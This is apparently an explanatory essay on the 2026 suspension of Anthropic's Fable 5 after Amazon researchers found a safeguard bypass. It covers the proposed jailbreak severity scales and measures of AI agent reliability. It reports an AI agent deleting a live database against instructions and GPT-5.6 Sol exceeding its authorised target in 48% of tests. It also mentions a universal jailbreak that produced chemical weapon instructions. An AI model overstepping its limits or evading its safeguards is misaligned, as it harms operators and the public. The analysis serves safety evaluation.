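Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access to the less restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the following days, largely from unnamed sources. One source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

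On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called government officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The call was surprising because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5.30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable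 by about 10 p.m.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

The government was concerned about the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that Mythos was better at hacking than other companies' models. Fable has the same underlying abilities, and only its safeguards keep ordinary users from accessing them. A small gap in those safeguards might be the first sign of a larger one. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

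Anthropic responded by testing whether other models could produce the same results as Amazon's method. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also match Fable's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These particular answers therefore gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

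That is a strong reply to the examples in the report, but it doesn't fully answer the government's worry. Weaker models can find the same flaws, but that doesn't show what Fable might have found in harder code with the same method. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Its case would be stronger if an outside group had published tests on harder targets.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak "minor" at most, but says Techzine knows little about the details.

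Part of the dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Amazon's method got an answer that the classifiers were supposed to block, so the word is technically fair. But if the answer fell within the safety margin, as Anthropic believes, nothing dangerous got through, and the word suggests something much more serious.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that the classifier Anthropic trained in response added false positives to a product users had already found too restrictive. If the blocked work really was routine defence, the change probably did little for security and made the product worse for defenders. It may still have been worth making to get the model back, but that benefit is political.

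### Anthropic's severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious the finding was. Soon after Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

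| Axis | What it measures | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest if it greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | Zero if it works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Higher if the model does most of the work |
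| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Highest if it is public, zero if it takes months of specialist work to find |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get an initial level. The grader can raise this level but not lower it. For example, a jailbreak that works only once might still deserve a higher rating if it uncovers a critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

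Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today has zero capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, since other available models produced the same results. Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended because of that finding, helped write the scale. The low rating is convenient for Anthropic, but the principle is sensible, because shutting down a model whenever someone got an answer available elsewhere would stop very few attacks.

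### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own scale. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the scale keeps the same four ideas under slightly different names. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

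The forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. It combines capability gain and scope into a severity rating, and ease of deployment and discovery into a likelihood rating. Their sum gives a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum for the result, which limits how far the other scores can move it.

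The forum's ceiling should prevent a jailbreak that gives only slight help from getting a very high rating, which can happen when points are simply added. Suppose one jailbreak gives an attacker slight help (1 point) but is broad, easy and public (3 points each), for a total of 10. Another gives expert-level help (3 points) but is narrow, difficult and secret (0 points each), for a total of 3. Simple addition makes the first look far more serious. On Anthropic's scale, a grader could raise the second jailbreak's rating but couldn't lower the first's.

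Anthropic and the forum also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic reserves it for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts. The forum gives it when the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards. The forum's version is easier to test, because a tester can directly compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. But a jailbreak that gives full access to a weak model might then get a high score, unless the grader also checks whether existing tools can do the same.

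Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but criticise how companies use such ratings. Developers usually grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish, and a company that promotes its security has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published rules, appeals to an independent expert and eventually an outside organisation to receive and grade reports. They wrote in August, before the forum released its version, but the forum is an association of developers, so a shared scale alone wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

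They also want similar scales for other dangers. Both current versions cover only cybersecurity, but some of the most serious jailbreaks involve chemical and biological weapons. Reporting these can be difficult. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable and publish it later by agreement, but people in its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks need the company's consent to disclose what they find.

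Both scales also have the shifting standard that critics dislike in safety tests for open-weight models. If a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a Fable jailbreak that gives the same help may drop to a rating of zero, even though the help is just as dangerous and more people can get it.

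## Why a good demonstration does not show reliability

A demonstration shows only that a system can succeed once. One success is enough for an attacker attempting a jailbreak, but someone who relies on a chatbot at work needs it to be right nearly every time. Even if the company didn't pick its best attempt, a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of getting through a single demonstration. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, because a system with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run.

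### The best result, the average and every time

Suppose a tester gives a system the same task k times, and each try independently succeeds with probability p. The average success rate is p. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one try succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a system solves a task 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight tries succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2⁸, or 99.9997%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Pass@k is a fair measure when something can pick out the successful try, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. Without such a check, the user has eight answers and no way to tell which are right.

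Launch announcements sometimes use scores of the first kind. Willison notes that OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra include 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). If the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 70%, and the chance of succeeding all four times could be as low as 24%.

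*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how consistently a model handles customer service. The model talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The paper introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds at the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

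Converting an average success rate into pass^k requires knowing how the failures are spread across tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its average would be 50%, its pass^8 about 33% and its pass@8 about 67%. A system with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but a pass^8 of 0.4% and a pass@8 of 99.6%.

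GPT-5's pattern is much more useful, because people can learn which tasks to give it. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures the difference by dividing pass^k by the average success rate, which gives 67% for GPT-5's pattern and under 1% for the other.

### Long tasks and corrected errors

A task with many steps is like a series of repeated attempts that must all succeed. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of going right, the whole task has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that to 90% would require about 99.9% accuracy at each step.

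This arithmetic holds only if one mistake ruins the task, but a system can often notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and the system retries each of those steps once, with the same 99% chance of success. The chance that a step stays wrong falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the system gets all 100 steps right about 90% of the time. Programming often works this way, because tests can reveal a fault before anyone uses the program.

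Correction doesn't help if the check misses the error or the retry repeats it. It also comes too late when the step can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the programming company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Noticing the mistake afterwards would not by itself restore the data.

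### The Princeton study of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested whether AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps, had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated tries.
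- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures.
- Safety, in this study, is how often the agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because of errors in the test. Each agent tried each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

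For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeeded. Five successes in five tries give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents' stated confidence came to match their actual success more closely, and the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But agents still often failed at tasks they had solved on another try, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when tools failed, perhaps because a failed tool usually returns an error message, but many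 did worse when given the same instructions in different words.

Users may have gained a lot even though the reliability score rose slowly. An agent that improves from zero successes in five tries to four is far more useful, but it gets a lower consistency score under this formula. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 50% to 80%, its pass^8 rises from 0.4% to 17%. The study is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make behaviour steadier. It is weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the newest models it tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each.

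### How long a task can be at 50% and 80% success

METR's *time horizon* helps show how much easier tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. METR measures how long skilled people take on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this chance is one half. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes faster than a person would.

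In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the same model's horizon as about four hours on the chart for 80% success. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of at least four.

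If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four, METR's type of curve gives

chance of success = 16 / (16 + t)

where t is the human time in hours. This would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 10-minute estimate also falls where the curve fits badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 10 minutes.

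METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a January note, METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

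Companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work.

METR and OpenAI measure time differently, which explains part of the gap. METR's human testers are new to each task, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Four hours on METR's scale could therefore be as little as 24 minutes for an experienced employee, which isn't far from OpenAI's 16. Naam gets his larger gaps, 33-fold and 41-fold, by comparing the company data with horizons for newer models, which were extrapolated from a general capability index. He is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of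 an ordinary working task, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A test result also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player must work out without instructions. Testers connect a model to the games through a *harness*, a program that passes each game state to the model and each move back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

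| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither harness gives a definitive score. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a developer can achieve with OpenAI's own features. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. A developer who leaves such features off may get a much weaker system from the same model.

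Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

Choosing the best setting after a test can also raise a score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement listed 98.6% before OpenAI published 99.9%. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may have switched from the result at maximum effort to the higher one at high effort. The difference is small here, but in the Standard harness the choice of effort changes the score by 45 points.

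Users may not be able to choose the tested setting or even the tested model. ChatGPT Plus subscribers who select GPT-6, for example, don't get Astra.

The safeguards in a test can also differ from those in the product. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, but OpenAI ran Sol without the product's safeguards. Live Science repeats Sol's result without mentioning this, so it looks like a measurement of the product. Astra's 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of trials.

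Leaving out safeguards can also make a product look better, because a model without classifiers never loses points for a blocked request. The "with fallback" scores for Claude Fable avoid this problem. Long jobs raise another problem because one session with an agent can include hundreds of tool calls, as cozypet notes in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If a classifier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging each call, a job with 400 independent calls would have a 33% chance of at least one interruption or switch to a weaker model.

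### Twenty questions through one system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 factual questions. The chatbot has a strong model that gets 4.2% of answers wrong and a weaker one that gets 12.2% wrong. Live Science reports these hallucination rates from OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI briefly changed Astra's published rate to 2.0% before restoring 4.2%, so that rate is somewhat uncertain.

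The router sends 14 questions to the strong model and six to the weaker one. A safety classifier, there to stop jailbreaks, then wrongly flags two of the 14, which fall back to the weaker model. The strong model therefore answers 12 questions and the weaker one eight. The expected number of wrong answers is

12 × 0.042 + 8 × 0.122 = 1.48

and, if errors are independent, the chance of having none is

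0.958¹² × 0.878⁸ = 0.21

The system is right 92.6% of the time on average, yet four users in five would get at least one wrong answer. The table changes one part at a time:

| Arrangement | Expected wrong answers | Chance of no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model answers everything | 0.84 | 42% |
| Router, without fallback | 1.32 | 25% |
| Router and two false positives | 1.48 | 21% |
| The same, but the weaker model declines half the questions it would get wrong | 0.99 | 36% |
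| Weaker model answers everything | 2.44 | 7% |

Most of the loss comes from the router, which affects six questions while the classifier affects two. A good router would do better than the table suggests, because it would send easy questions to the weaker model. The classifier doesn't choose questions by difficulty, so someone who asks only about toxicology could get the result in the last row.

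Errors in one conversation also tend to cluster. If a model misunderstands a subject, it may get five related questions wrong for one user and none for another. Clustering does not change the expected number of errors, but more users get only correct answers and a few get many wrong ones. In every case, the user still has to find out which answers are wrong. When a model declines to answer, the user learns which questions need another source.

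### What people gain from imperfect systems

There are several strong reasons for optimism. If OpenAI's internal rates are right, Astra makes about a third as many factual errors as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR finds that the length of the tasks models can complete has grown at similar rates whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%, so the increase hasn't come only from accepting more failures.

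Companies also repaired many launch faults quickly, including GPT-5's broken switch. But people noticed that fault at once, whereas Anthropic's less obvious server faults took much longer to fix. Fast repairs are therefore more reassuring about failures that users can easily see than about less obvious ones.

An agent that often fails can still save time if someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task, using the agent saves time on average when

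c < p × T

If a task takes three hours by hand and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, using the agent saves time on average as long as giving instructions and checking the result take less than 1.38 hours. If they take half an hour, the average time falls from 3 hours to 2.12. OpenAI's researchers evidently value this help. In a survey, their median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. They work for a company that sells such agents, but they also know how often the agents fail.

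The calculation assumes that the check finds the mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* warns that work can look finished and still need substantial correction. Success also varies between jobs, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. When checking a fact takes as long as looking it up, asking the chatbot first saves no time, however accurate it is.

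The cost of a missed failure matters as much as its frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures by agents are harmless but some are catastrophic, so an average can hide the ones that matter. Different uses can therefore accept different failures:

| Use | Failures it can tolerate | Failures it can't tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting names or ideas | Many bad suggestions, different results each time | Few, since the user can discard them |
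| Writing code with good tests | Failed attempts and retries | Faults the tests miss |
| Legal or medical research | "I don't know", slow answers | Invented facts or sources that nobody checks |
| Refunds without human review | Handing a case to a person | Wrong payments, different decisions in identical cases |
| Security testing | A clear refusal | An unnoticed switch to a weaker model |
| Public access to dangerous capabilities | Some false positives | One jailbreak that gives serious new help |

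How reliable a system needs to be can change without any change to the model. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the output before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant when someone reviews its work. If a company removes that review, the failures on the other 10% reach its customers.
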